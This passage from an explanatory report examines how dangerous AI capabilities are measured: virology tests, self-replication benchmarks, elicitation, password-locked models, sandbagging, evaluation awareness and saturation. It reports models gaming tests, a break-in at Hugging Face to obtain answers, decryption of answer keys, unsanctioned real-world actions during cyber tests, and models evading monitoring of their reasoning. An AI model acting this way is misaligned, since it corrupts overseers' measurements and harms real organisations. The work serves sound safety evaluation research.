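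Desai and colleagues applied Campbell and Fiske's checks to models' actual scores. After dropping eight benchmarks with technical problems, they compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models. Tests of reasoning agreed with tests of knowledge about as well as they agreed with one another, and statistically, reasoning and knowledge were close to a single ability. Giving each model separate scores for the two, instead of one shared score, improved predictions of its answers by only 0.011 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

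They then found that sharing an answer format had about twice the effect of sharing a subject on how similarly two benchmarks rank models (0.275 against 0.138). When they distinguished only between tests marked by an AI model and all other tests, the effect of the subject disappeared. For a developer, two biology tests in the same format therefore provide less evidence than two independent tests would, because they may agree only because they share a format, such as multiple choice.

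As long as virology skill rises with general ability, the overlap between them does not matter much for thresholds, because a test of general ability still gives warning. That warning can be wrong for a specialised model that knows a great deal of biology and little else, or for a capable model whose developer has removed the dangerous knowledge. Desai and colleagues did not separate out general ability, so they cannot say how much the tests would still differ once it was taken into account. Their benchmarks also involved only single exchanges, while the agents that worry cyber experts work through hundreds of steps.

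### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is perhaps the most carefully designed biology test. It is one of the three public biology benchmarks that developers use most often, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. OpenAI's o3 was tested on a version of it in 2025.

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes a test meant to measure tacit knowledge, the kind that researchers pick up in lab meetings and corridors instead of from textbooks. Sixty-eight virologists contributed more than 500 questions based on problems from their own work. Each question describes an experiment, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it, and the test's developers removed any that non-experts could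 answer with a web search. That left 322 questions, of which 221 include an image.

To get a human baseline, SecureBio gave virologists questions matched to the areas they said they knew best. They averaged 22.1%, which is less poor than it looks because guessing rarely works on this test. A test-taker must select every correct statement and no wrong ones, so a guesser judging five statements has a one in 32 chance of being right, compared with one in five on an ordinary multiple-choice question.

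Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first AI model to beat the median virologist, and by spring 2025 o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on matched questions. In the latest results, from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's newest flagship model scored about 61%, nearly three times the expert average, with the filters that block dangerous biology requests switched off. The score excludes questions the model refused to answer, so it reflects the model's knowledge on the questions it answered, not what an ordinary user would get.

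SecureBio has also written a second version, VCT-v2, that is harder to pass through shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra again scored about 61%. Its score should have dropped if it had been relying on clues in the wording, as the models did with the Glianorex. This is good evidence against irrelevant easiness, unless the new questions are easier in some other way.

It is less clear what it means to beat the experts. The answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, so a high score shows that a model is good at finding the expert consensus. SecureBio was surprised by how poorly individual experts did at this, and noticed a few cases in which AI models consistently disagreed with the key. Somebody then has to decide whether the models or the key are right. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a similar problem in the history of temperature. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched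 what felt hot. Later the thermometer proved more accurate than touch, and people stopped using touch as the standard. Virology doesn't yet have a comparable way to check the experts, other than running the experiment.

The test covers one part of "help a novice make a weapon", the troubleshooting of virology experiments, which is a serious obstacle for beginners. SecureBio left out general molecular and cell biology, along with a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous. The test also does not require a model to plan a project, obtain materials, guide someone's hands-on work, keep track of weeks of work or deploy anything. SecureBio says the test "does not measure hazardousness per se", because all the methods in it are standard ones that researchers use every day.

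Righetti's objection that a beginner might not know what to ask applies here too. SecureBio partly agrees but replies that manuals and the same chatbots can take a beginner as far as the first failed experiment. The virologists who wrote the questions chose problems they thought people couldn't solve without an experienced adviser. SecureBio's reply is plausible, but only a trial with beginners can test it.

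Other tests cover some of the missing parts. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's account of several new ones. In one, GPT-6.2 Astra had to run a simulated laboratory project with harmless organisms and a well-equipped facility, which meant designing the experiment, operating the instruments, recovering from its mistakes and interpreting the data over what would have been several weeks. OpenAI has not yet worked out what result would be worrying. In another, two leading experts in pandemic science used a version without safeguards to look for ideas for new biological threats, and found the model weak at combining known concepts creatively. That result bears on the threshold for novel weapons, but not on whether the model could help a novice copy a known weapon, which does not require creativity.

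Scores on the separate biology tests do not rise and fall together, which is a reason to keep several of them. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points higher than earlier models on the VCT and slightly higher on a test about human pathogens, but lower on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised biological knowledge.

The human baseline also makes it hard to rule out danger from a low VCT score. Virologists average 22% in their own specialities and still do successful laboratory work for a living, so a high score cannot be necessary for competence in the laboratory. People make up for what they don't know by trying things, asking colleagues and using their hands, and a novice with a chatbot could do some of that too. A model that scored 20% might therefore still be a useful adviser. The high scores of current models do remove one argument for placing them below the threshold, which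 is that they know too little practical virology.

### Self-replication: two tests and two verdicts

Self-replication, in which an AI model makes working copies of itself without human help, is a common example of a red line. A model that could do it outside its developer's control would be very hard to shut down. Two research groups tested for it within five months of each other and reached opposite conclusions.

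*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a December 2024 paper by Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai, reported that two openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, could replicate themselves. The researchers put each model into a scaffold that let it run commands, and told it to replicate. A trial succeeded if a separate, live copy was running at the end. Llama succeeded in 50% of trials and Qwen in 90%. The researchers contrasted these results with those of OpenAI and Google, which had reported the lowest level of risk for much stronger models.

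In April 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *RepliBench*. They identified four things a model would have to do to spread in the world: get hold of its own weights, obtain money and other resources, set itself up on new computers, and keep running there for a long time. They wrote 86 tasks in 20 families to cover these.

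| | Fudan study | RepliBench |
|---|---|---|
| What the model had to do | Start a live copy of itself | Complete separate tasks in acquiring weights, resources and computers, and in staying active |
| Best result | Success in 90% of trials (Qwen2.5 72B) | Better than even odds within ten attempts on 15 of 20 task families (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| Verdict | Red line crossed | No credible threat yet, but rapid improvement |

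The results do not contradict each other. The best model on RepliBench could rent computers from cloud providers and write programs that spread by themselves, but it had trouble passing the identity checks that companies run on new customers and could not set up copies that would reliably last. The Fudan test had no identity checks, no bills and nobody trying to remove the copy. It measured quite directly whether a model can make a copy without help, but if the construct, in Messick's terms, is escape from human control, the test left out most of it.

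They also have a better defence than it may seem, because anyone can download the weights of Llama or Qwen. Part of RepliBench tests whether a model can get hold of its weights. That is a large obstacle when the developer keeps them on a guarded server, but Llama and Qwen don't face it. RepliBench also has a gap, because a model that passes every part separately may still fail to combine them. A model that fails one part may also get past it with a little help from a person, as Black and colleagues point out.

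Later results have moved in the direction both groups expected. In March 2025 Pan and colleagues reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could replicate, including some small enough to run on a personal computer. The UK institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that success rates on the institute's self-replication tests had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. But a 60% success rate on separate tasks does not show whether a model could complete all of them in a row while people were trying to stop it. The red line has to specify whether it means copying, spreading or surviving, and the test has to measure that ability.

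### Scores that models earn by other means

A model may have been trained on the test questions or close variants of them, a problem called contamination. Messick mentions a human equivalent, in which readers taking a comprehension test already know the passage. Bean and colleagues give the example of GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. When researchers wrote new problems of the same kind, models did significantly worse on them, probably because the old ones were in their training data. This can happen without bad faith, since developers train on vast amounts of internet text and keep adjusting their methods to whichever benchmark is popular.

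The size of the effect is easy to estimate if one knows how many questions leaked. Suppose a model has memorised a share *c* of the answers and would get a share *p* of the others right by its own ability. Its score is then

$$s = c + (1-c)\,p$$

If a fifth of the questions had leaked, a score of 61% would correspond to a true ability of about 51%. Half the questions would have to have leaked for the true ability to be only 22%, the virologists' score. So contamination can easily distort a comparison between two similar models, but it is much less likely to explain a threefold lead over experts.

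Contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is. Although this seems like the safer mistake, it can mislead a developer who compares each new model with the last. If the old model had memorised part of the test and the new one had not, their scores could be similar even though the new model is more capable. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some questions secret and marking test files with a unique string of characters, so that developers can find those files in their training data.

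Models can also cheat. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, found models that exploited the testing software, or test cases they could see, instead of doing the task (cited in *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban's 2026 survey of 373 studies). For instance, a model asked to write a function that sorts any list might write one that recognises the lists in the test and returns stored answers. Ulurmak and Kurban caution that such cases come from particular tasks and scaffolds and do not show how common cheating is.

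Testers have no obvious way to score a model that cheats. Suppose it solves 50 tasks out of 100 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. If the testers count cheating as success, the score is 70%. If they count it as failure, the score is 50%, which may be too low, because the model might have solved some of those 20 tasks properly without the shortcut. Testers who want to rule out a danger should be especially wary of scoring this way. Leaving the 20 out gives 62.5%, which assumes they were about as hard as the rest. The only real remedy is to close the loophole and run the tasks again.

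The most serious case so far happened in 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to a test. Their score was invalid because it didn't show how well they would have done on the questions themselves.

However, the break-in was evidence of a different ability, carrying out cyberattacks, and it was stronger evidence than most cyber benchmarks provide. The target was a real company, and breaking into it was not the task, as it would be in a capture-the-flag exercise. For a threshold about cyberattacks, a break-in like this is closer to Cronbach and Meehl's outside measure than a set of puzzles is.

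One break-in does not show that a model has crossed such a threshold. OpenAI's "Critical" level refers to many well-defended systems, and a single success is weak evidence of how often a model would succeed elsewhere or against better defences. But it does set a lower bound on what the models can do, and a low score on a cyber benchmark doesn't change that. Testers who had looked only at the final scores would have discarded the result and missed the attack, so they also have to read the record of how a model got its answers.

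## The elicitation gap: what a model can do and what testers saw

A test can measure the right ability and still produce too low a score if the testers don't get the model to do its best. Elicitation is the work of drawing out that best performance. The elicitation gap is the difference between what testers got a model to do and what a determined user could get it to do. A developer can correctly place a model below a threshold only if this gap is smaller than the distance between the score and the threshold.

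*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it does well on a representative set of tasks with the tester's prompts. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would make it do well, even if nobody has found that prompt. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt doesn't count because it supplies the ability. A tester worried about attackers might want to include the dictionary anyway, since an attacker could get one.

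The gap can also be negative, because a developer can fine-tune its model and switch off its refusals, which most users cannot.

### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

The wording of a prompt can change how well a model does, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the task. Greenblatt and colleagues cite an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A tester who poses as a novice in a biology test might therefore get worse advice than a real novice could get by copying a scientist's prompt.

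Models also fail for trivial reasons. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, list some that a person could quickly resolve, such as a CAPTCHA, a limit on how often a program may contact a website, or an unresponsive button. They asked an AI agent to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's store. The agent succeeded, but a person had to step in when it forgot where it had stored some login details. An automated benchmark without that help might well have recorded a failure.

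The scaffold can matter far more than any of this. GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows rose from 5% to 71% in a new scaffold. But for software tasks, METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found little evidence that testers who use plain, general-purpose scaffolds underestimate every model they test.

METR normally uses two scaffolds of its own, ReAct and Triframe. In ReAct, the model takes an action, receives the result and repeats. In Triframe, before each step, one copy of the model gives strategic advice, several others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. METR compared these scaffolds with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, commercial programming tools that each company has tuned to its own models. It compared them by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time.

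To check whether any difference was more than luck, METR resampled its results many times and counted how often the commercial tool did better. With Anthropic's Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would produce. With OpenAI's GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so if anything the commercial tool did worse. Neither difference was statistically significant.

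The commercial tools may have been at a disadvantage because their makers designed them for users who check in on the work. GPT-5 ended many runs by offering further help, although no user was present. In one run, Opus 4.5 reached the last step of a four-step plan, assessed its solution as not very good, and submitted it anyway. METR thinks that some extra prompting against giving up early could make the agents moderately better. METR also found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, and it corrected those scores. It noticed the fault only because it read the runs in which the commercial tools had done much worse than its own tools.

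METR's null result is compatible with the fourteenfold jump for GPT-4 Turbo. A scaffold probably helps most when it gives a model something it lacked, such as a way to run code and see the result, and all four scaffolds in METR's comparison already let the model act and see the result. The finding is somewhat reassuring for testers who measure programming with a decent general scaffold, but much less so for those who test for cyberattacks, because a skilled attacker may build specialised tools that no tester has tried.

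### Attempts and computing time

A success rate of 5% per try looks negligible. But by the formula for independent tries, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, the chance of at least one success in 30 tries is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{30} \approx 79\%$$

If a model succeeds at a task in 5% of tries, a tester who makes only ten tries has a 60% chance of seeing no success (0.95¹⁰) and may conclude that the model cannot do it.

The formula fails when the tries are not independent. A model with a fixed misconception will repeat the same mistake 30 times. An average can also hide differences between tasks. If a model has a 10% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest, its average for a single try is still 5%, but after 30 tries it will solve about 48% of the tasks, not 79%. An attacker will do better than the formula predicts if they learn from each failure, and worse if a clumsy first attempt alerts the defenders.

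Computing time has a similar effect within a single attempt. Testers usually measure it in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and stop the run when the model reaches a set limit. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. If any mistake ends the run, the chance of completing the attack is about 3% (0.9³²). If the limit leaves room to retry each failed step once, and the retries are independent, the chance of getting each step right rises to 99% and the chance of completing the attack rises to about 72%.

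The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests AI models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that they have to break into step by step. According to *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis of how Anthropic's Mythos Preview compares with other models, results on one such range vary considerably with the number of tokens a model can use, so the institute plots them against that number. Opus 4.6 completed 28 of the range's 32 steps in the best of ten attempts. If the testers had counted only complete attacks, they would have scored this as zero, yet an attacker who could handle the last four steps would have found the model extremely useful.

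More computing time does not always help. METR worried that Claude Code needed more tokens than ReAct, so it raised the budget for Opus 4.5 from 8 million to 32 million tokens, but the estimated time horizon barely changed. This check is useful for any tester because a score that has stopped rising with the budget is better evidence of a model's limit than one that is still rising. But it tests only one source of the gap, and the scaffold can be another, since GPT-4 Turbo might have stayed near 5% in its first scaffold on any budget.

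Cost is the main reason testers stop early. Kapoor and colleagues report that an Anthropic experiment in which Claude agents built a C compiler cost about $20,000. A benchmark of 100 tasks that size would cost $2 million for a single attempt at each. Testers need many tasks to measure a model's average performance, so they tend to spend little on each, while a criminal can spend everything on the one task that has to succeed. Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing the success rate per dollar, or over many attempts, alongside a model's best result, because one lucky success shows that something is possible but not how often it would happen.

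### Refusals and versions without safeguards

Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add classifiers, separate programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous ones. A tester who counts a refusal as a failure is measuring these safeguards, which people can often get round. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that every system the institute tested was still open to some kind of bypass. The institute's specialists took minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, in one generation of models and several hours in the next. That is a large improvement in protection, but a model that answers a dangerous question after a few hours of such work still has the ability to answer it.

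For this reason, developers give testers versions with the safeguards switched off. SecureBio tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. Some had all the public version's safeguards. Another had the biological classifiers switched off but could still refuse requests, and a "railfree" version had neither the classifiers nor the refusals.

On a test of whether a model can get round the screening that companies use to catch dangerous DNA orders, the versions with full safeguards refused every request, while the railfree version refused none and scored 69.8%. A tester with access only to the public version would have recorded no successes, and could not have known whether the model was unable to do the task or the safeguards had stopped it.

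With only its classifiers off, the model refused 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them with theirs off. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The model's ability had barely changed (GPT-6 Astra had scored 72.8% without safeguards), so the fault was in its safeguards, which a capability score alone would not have shown.

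A tester who cannot get a version without refusals can instead leave the refused questions out of the score. Suppose a model faces 200 questions, refuses 80 and answers 72 of the other 120 correctly. Its raw score is 36% and its refusal-corrected score is 60%. The corrected score assumes that the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused. If the refused questions were harder and it would have got only 40% of them right, its true score is 52%. SecureBio corrects scores this way on the Virology Capabilities Test and its other knowledge tests.

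Some refusals are also hard to spot. On the DNA test, GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. A tester who counts only outright refusals will miss this and may underestimate the model, because the same help might work with the dangerous sequence.

SecureBio had 18 days for all of this, which is very little time to discover what users will find out over the following year, even with the developer's help. It got access on 26 October 2026, delivered preliminary findings four days later, received updated versions on 6 November and handed in its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. OpenAI had suggested ways to get the best performance, and such advice can shorten the search, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

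### Further training and hidden abilities

Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on examples of the task, is the most powerful tool testers have. But if a model does well only after fine-tuning, it may have had the ability all along or it may have just learned it. To separate these possibilities, researchers hide an ability they know a model has and test which methods recover it.

According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), they usually either instruct the model to do badly or train it to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. The password-locked model is the harder test because the tester has no instruction to override.

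Greenblatt and colleagues introduced password-locked models in 2024. In one experiment, they trained a model that was good at programming to imitate a far weaker one whenever the password was missing, then tried to recover the ability without using the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good example often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information.

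The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. When the examples came from a mediocre model, the locked model often ended up well short of its real ability, however many it saw. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that this weakened Anthropic's case for Claude 3, which had been fine-tuned on examples from an earlier and presumably weaker Claude. The problem gets worse as models improve, because people can't write good examples of a skill that no person has.

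A tester who lacks good examples can let the model attempt problems and reward correct answers. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming. In mathematics it did badly when the locked model imitated a weaker one that hardly ever solved a problem, because even repeated tries produced almost no correct answers to reward.

In early 2025, Hofstätter and colleagues compared a wider range of methods in *The Elicitation Game*. They found that prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities, but only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Activation steering, which means changing the numbers inside a model while it runs, failed. Le, Tan and Williams-King revisited that failure in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) and found that it depended on the steering method.

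As a model works through a question, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activations, which can be treated as a point *h* in space. Le and colleagues recorded these points when a locked model was answering honestly and when it was hiding its ability, and found the direction *v* that separates the two. Earlier attempts at steering had pushed the activations some distance along such a direction. Le and colleagues instead removed whatever value the model had along it and put in the honest value, *t\**:

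$$h \;\mapsto\; h-(h^{\top}v)\,v+t^{*}v$$

They call this grafting. It works better than a push because the lock releases abruptly. In one model, accuracy stayed near the hidden level until the value was about 60% of the way to the honest one, then jumped. A tester who had pushed the model halfway would have seen no improvement and might have concluded that it had no hidden capability.

Each method's score is the share of the difference between hidden and honest performance that it recovered. A score above 100% means the model did slightly better than it had with the password.

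| Method | Eleven password-locked models | Lock reinforced by circuit-breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 90% to 103% | 19% at most |
| Grafting | 94% to 101% | −11% |
| Adding random noise to the model | 0% to 3% | Not reported |

The worrying results are in the last column, which covers models given circuit-breaking, a further kind of training that scrambles a model's internal activations whenever the password is missing. These models still had the ability, since they did almost as well as before when given the password, but neither grafting nor fine-tuning recovered much of it. Le and colleagues note that attacks tailored to each input have beaten circuit-breaking in other settings. A tester who tried only the methods in the table would have reported a large and real ability as absent.

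Even the good results overstate what a real tester could recover, because Le and colleagues found the honest value using recordings of the model answering with the password, which a real tester would not have. When they tried to recover hidden knowledge about hazardous biology, a few such recordings from grade-school science questions were enough to recover about 90% of it. Without the password, they recovered only about 28%. The direction they found for one way of hiding an ability also didn't work on another, as the one learned from a model told to do badly recovered almost nothing from a password-locked model.

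Researchers hid the abilities in all these models, and Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that an ability that becomes hidden in some other way may be harder to recover. In a small experiment, models that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that learned it at the end. Fine-tuning is still the best general method, and a tester with good examples has little excuse for skipping it. But failed fine-tuning is weaker evidence that an ability is missing than the success rates in the table suggest.

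### Underperformance on purpose

In the cases so far, the gap came from the tester or from a researcher who set out to hide something, but the model itself can also cause it. In strategic underperformance, or sandbagging, a model does worse on tests than it could because of its training or its own inclinations. A developer could train a model to sandbag in order to avoid regulation, much as Volkswagen built cars that ran cleaner during emissions tests. A model could also learn that high scores lead to consequences it is inclined to avoid, such as tighter restrictions.

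Le and colleagues built a small version of this by rewarding a model for answering wrongly whenever the prompt suggested a test and correctly otherwise. The model got 85% of questions right when nothing hinted at a test and 4% when a hint appeared in wording it had never seen, so it had learned to recognize such hints in general rather than a particular phrase. Grafting recovered almost all of the missing performance on multiple choice, but it failed in three of the four usable runs when the model had to write out its answers.

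Ordinary underperformance and sandbagging can produce the same score, so testers look for other signs, such as in the reasoning a model writes out before answering. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it had another AI model read GPT-5's reasoning. This monitoring caught GPT-5 cheating in many cases, so it could detect at least one kind of misbehaviour. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the monitoring helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. METR also asked OpenAI to fill in an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading.

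A clean record of a model's reasoning is much weaker evidence that the model is trying its best if it can plan without writing the plan down. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

Anthropic argued in its August 2026 risk report that its models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities, partly because in tests they were bad at keeping things out of their written reasoning. The commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks this is probably true for now but notes that the argument is circular, since a model with strong covert abilities could hide them in those tests too. He expects developers to catch conscious sandbagging over time. He thinks underperformance through lack of motivation clearly exists to some extent and is harder to catch. A model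 that does mediocre work because a task is tedious has no plan for a monitor to find. He doubts that this effect is currently large enough to be a serious problem on its own.

The published audits therefore give some reason to think that large, deliberate underperformance is not distorting current scores. They provide much less evidence about small shortfalls, which can make a model just over a threshold appear to be below it.

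### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Most kinds of strategic underperformance require it, because a model has to recognise a test before it can behave differently in one. But a model can also recognise a test and try just as hard, or harder.

Models now very often recognise tests of alignment, which look at how a model behaves rather than what it can do. UK AISI found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic's own figure for the same model is 43%, but it counts only transcripts in which the model appeared both to treat the situation as a test and to let that shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an AI investigator looked at the model's internal activations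 during Anthropic's behavioural audits, and another model scored how strongly they pointed to awareness. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

Neither figure measures how much awareness changes a score, or in which direction. cheema criticizes Anthropic for publishing almost nothing about this, and argues that the important measure is "evaluation invariance", the degree to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. A model could recognize every test and still behave as it would outside one.

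A model's awareness that it is being tested can raise its score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how Opus 4.6 took a test of finding obscure information on the web, realised which test it was, and decrypted the answers. Taken at face value, the resulting score would overstate the model's skill at searching, though the episode is fair evidence of other skills.

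Awareness of being tested can also make a model more careful. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the researcher peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to take an illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the figures come from one environment. If a benchmark counted those shortcuts as successes, the extra line would lower the model's score without reducing its ability.

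The method of adding or removing the hint at random is worth copying for capability tests. Simply comparing runs in which a model mentions that it may be in a test with runs in which it doesn't has two problems. Models may be more suspicious of tasks that are artificial or unusually hard, and those tasks would have different scores anyway. And if a model mentions a test in 96% of runs, only 20 runs out of 500 have no mention. Randomizing the hint avoids both problems, although a model that is already sure it is in a test will not react to another hint.

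Models may also treat alignment tests and capability tests differently. METR's *Notes* summarise a study from November 2026 in which Girit, Hariharan and Shor had AI agents investigate 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. Models may behave well when they suspect an alignment test and do their best when they recognise a capability test, which would be reassuring. But a model would also need to recognise capability tests in order to hide its ability on them, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) warns that capable models may moderate their performance there too.

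### How much elicitation is enough?

Nobody can try every prompt, tool and training method, so a standard for ruling out a dangerous ability shouldn't require it. If it did, no model could meet the standard, and it would be useless for deciding which models need stronger safeguards.

The usual reply is that testers only need to match the effort of a realistic attacker. A prompt that would take a thousand experts ten years to find doesn't make a model dangerous when an amateur uses it. The threshold often describes the attacker. For Anthropic's known-weapons threshold, this is someone with basic technical training, so a few weeks of expert elicitation on a version without safeguards may well exceed anything that person could manage. For its novel-weapons threshold, it is a team of recent PhDs with millions of dollars, and a few weeks of testing seems modest compared with what that team could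 do.

Outside testers often have less than that. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and ran a small number of tests. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. In its November summary on Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. That summary was also based on access through Anthropic's interface and some information from the company. An outside tester in this position depends on the developer's elicitation as well as its own.

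Giving a model the same resources as an attacker can also be dangerous. UK AISI gave models internet access in its cyber tests because an attacker would have it. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards switched off, went beyond the task and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October it was able to resume most of its testing, with tighter control of internet access and live monitoring. The new limits were necessary, but they may also mean that a model can do less in the test than it could for a criminal who works without them.

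Considering only one attacker also understates the risk, because a popular model has many users. Suppose each malicious user has a one in a thousand chance of getting dangerous help that works. A tester who makes 50 attempts with the same odds has about a 95% chance of seeing no successes. But if a thousand people try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. Testers therefore need to match the combined effort of everyone who might try, including what they learn from one another's successes.

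Despite these problems, the reply is basically right about misuse. It replaces an impossible demand with a question that can be answered at least roughly: did the testers use at least as much money, time and tooling as the people who might try to misuse the model? A developer can publish its budget, number of attempts and training methods, along with a curve showing whether the score was still rising when testing stopped. Readers can then judge whether the developer assumed a realistic attacker.

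The reply doesn't work when the model itself is holding back. A model that underperformed in a test of self-replication could later use its full ability without anyone drawing it out, so it doesn't matter how little effort an outsider would put in. The tester has to find out what the model can do when it tries. Fine-tuning on good examples is the best way to do that, but for a skill beyond any human expert, there may be nobody to write the examples.

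## Saturation and error bars: can the test see differences near the line?

Testers may choose the right tasks and get the model's best performance, yet still be unable to tell whether it has crossed a threshold, because models just below and just past the threshold would get the same score. This happens when a test saturates, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Claude Opus 4.6 saturated the automated tests that Anthropic had used to rule out that earlier models had crossed a threshold for automated AI research, and the company relied instead on a survey of its own staff.

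Suppose a harmless model can solve problems up to difficulty 6 and a dangerous one up to difficulty 8. A test with problems only up to difficulty 5 is saturated, because both models get full marks. A test with problems only at difficulty 9 is too hard, because both get zero. A test with four problems at difficulty 7 is at the right level but noisy. Models sometimes fail easy problems and get hard ones right by chance, so with only four problems, luck could put the two models in the wrong order. Adding more problems at difficulty 7 would fix this, but adding more easy problems to the saturated test would not help it tell the models apart.

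The highest score a model can reach may also be below 100%. If the answer key is wrong on 8% of the questions, a model that gets everything right will score about 92%, and its developer may think there is still room for improvement.

### Why only tasks near the model's limit are informative

Testers learn little from a result they could have predicted. In the statistical models that they usually fit to scores, the information in one attempt is proportional to

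$$p(1-p)$$

where *p* is the model's chance of success. This is 0.25 for a task the model solves half the time, 0.0475 at 95% and 0.0099 at 99%. One attempt at an even-odds task is therefore worth about five attempts at a task the model nearly always solves and 25 at one it almost never fails. A benchmark of 200 tasks sounds large, but if the model has a 99% chance on 190 of them and an even chance on the other ten, it is only as informative as about 18 well-chosen tasks.

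The same problem arises at the bottom of the scale. A model that fails all 20 attempts at a dangerous task looks incapable, but a model with a small chance of success could easily do the same. The highest success rate that is still compatible with 20 failures, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is the one at which 20 failures in a row would happen 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{20} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/20} \approx 14\%$$

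An attacker with a 14% chance per try would have about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. The testers would need about 300 attempts without a success to bring the limit down to 1%.

The calculation assumes that the 20 attempts are independent. If the model made five attempts at each of four tasks and always got the same result on the same task, the testers have only four independent results. Zero successes out of four is compatible with a true success rate as high as 53%. If a report gives "0 of 20" without the number of different tasks, a reader can't tell how much uncertainty the result carries.

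### How METR turns scores into hours

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is a good case for studying saturation because METR has published the measure's margins of error as models approached the limits of its tasks.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of a task. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the models. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate.

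Each model then attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results that gives the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

The number β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. The curve uses the logarithm of time, so going from one hour to two counts the same as going from ten to twenty.

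For Opus 4.6, METR estimated *h* at about 12 hours, and its results imply a β of roughly 0.6. By the formula, the model should then succeed on about 60% of six-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. The length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is much shorter:

$$12 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/0.6} \approx 1.2 \text{ hours}$$

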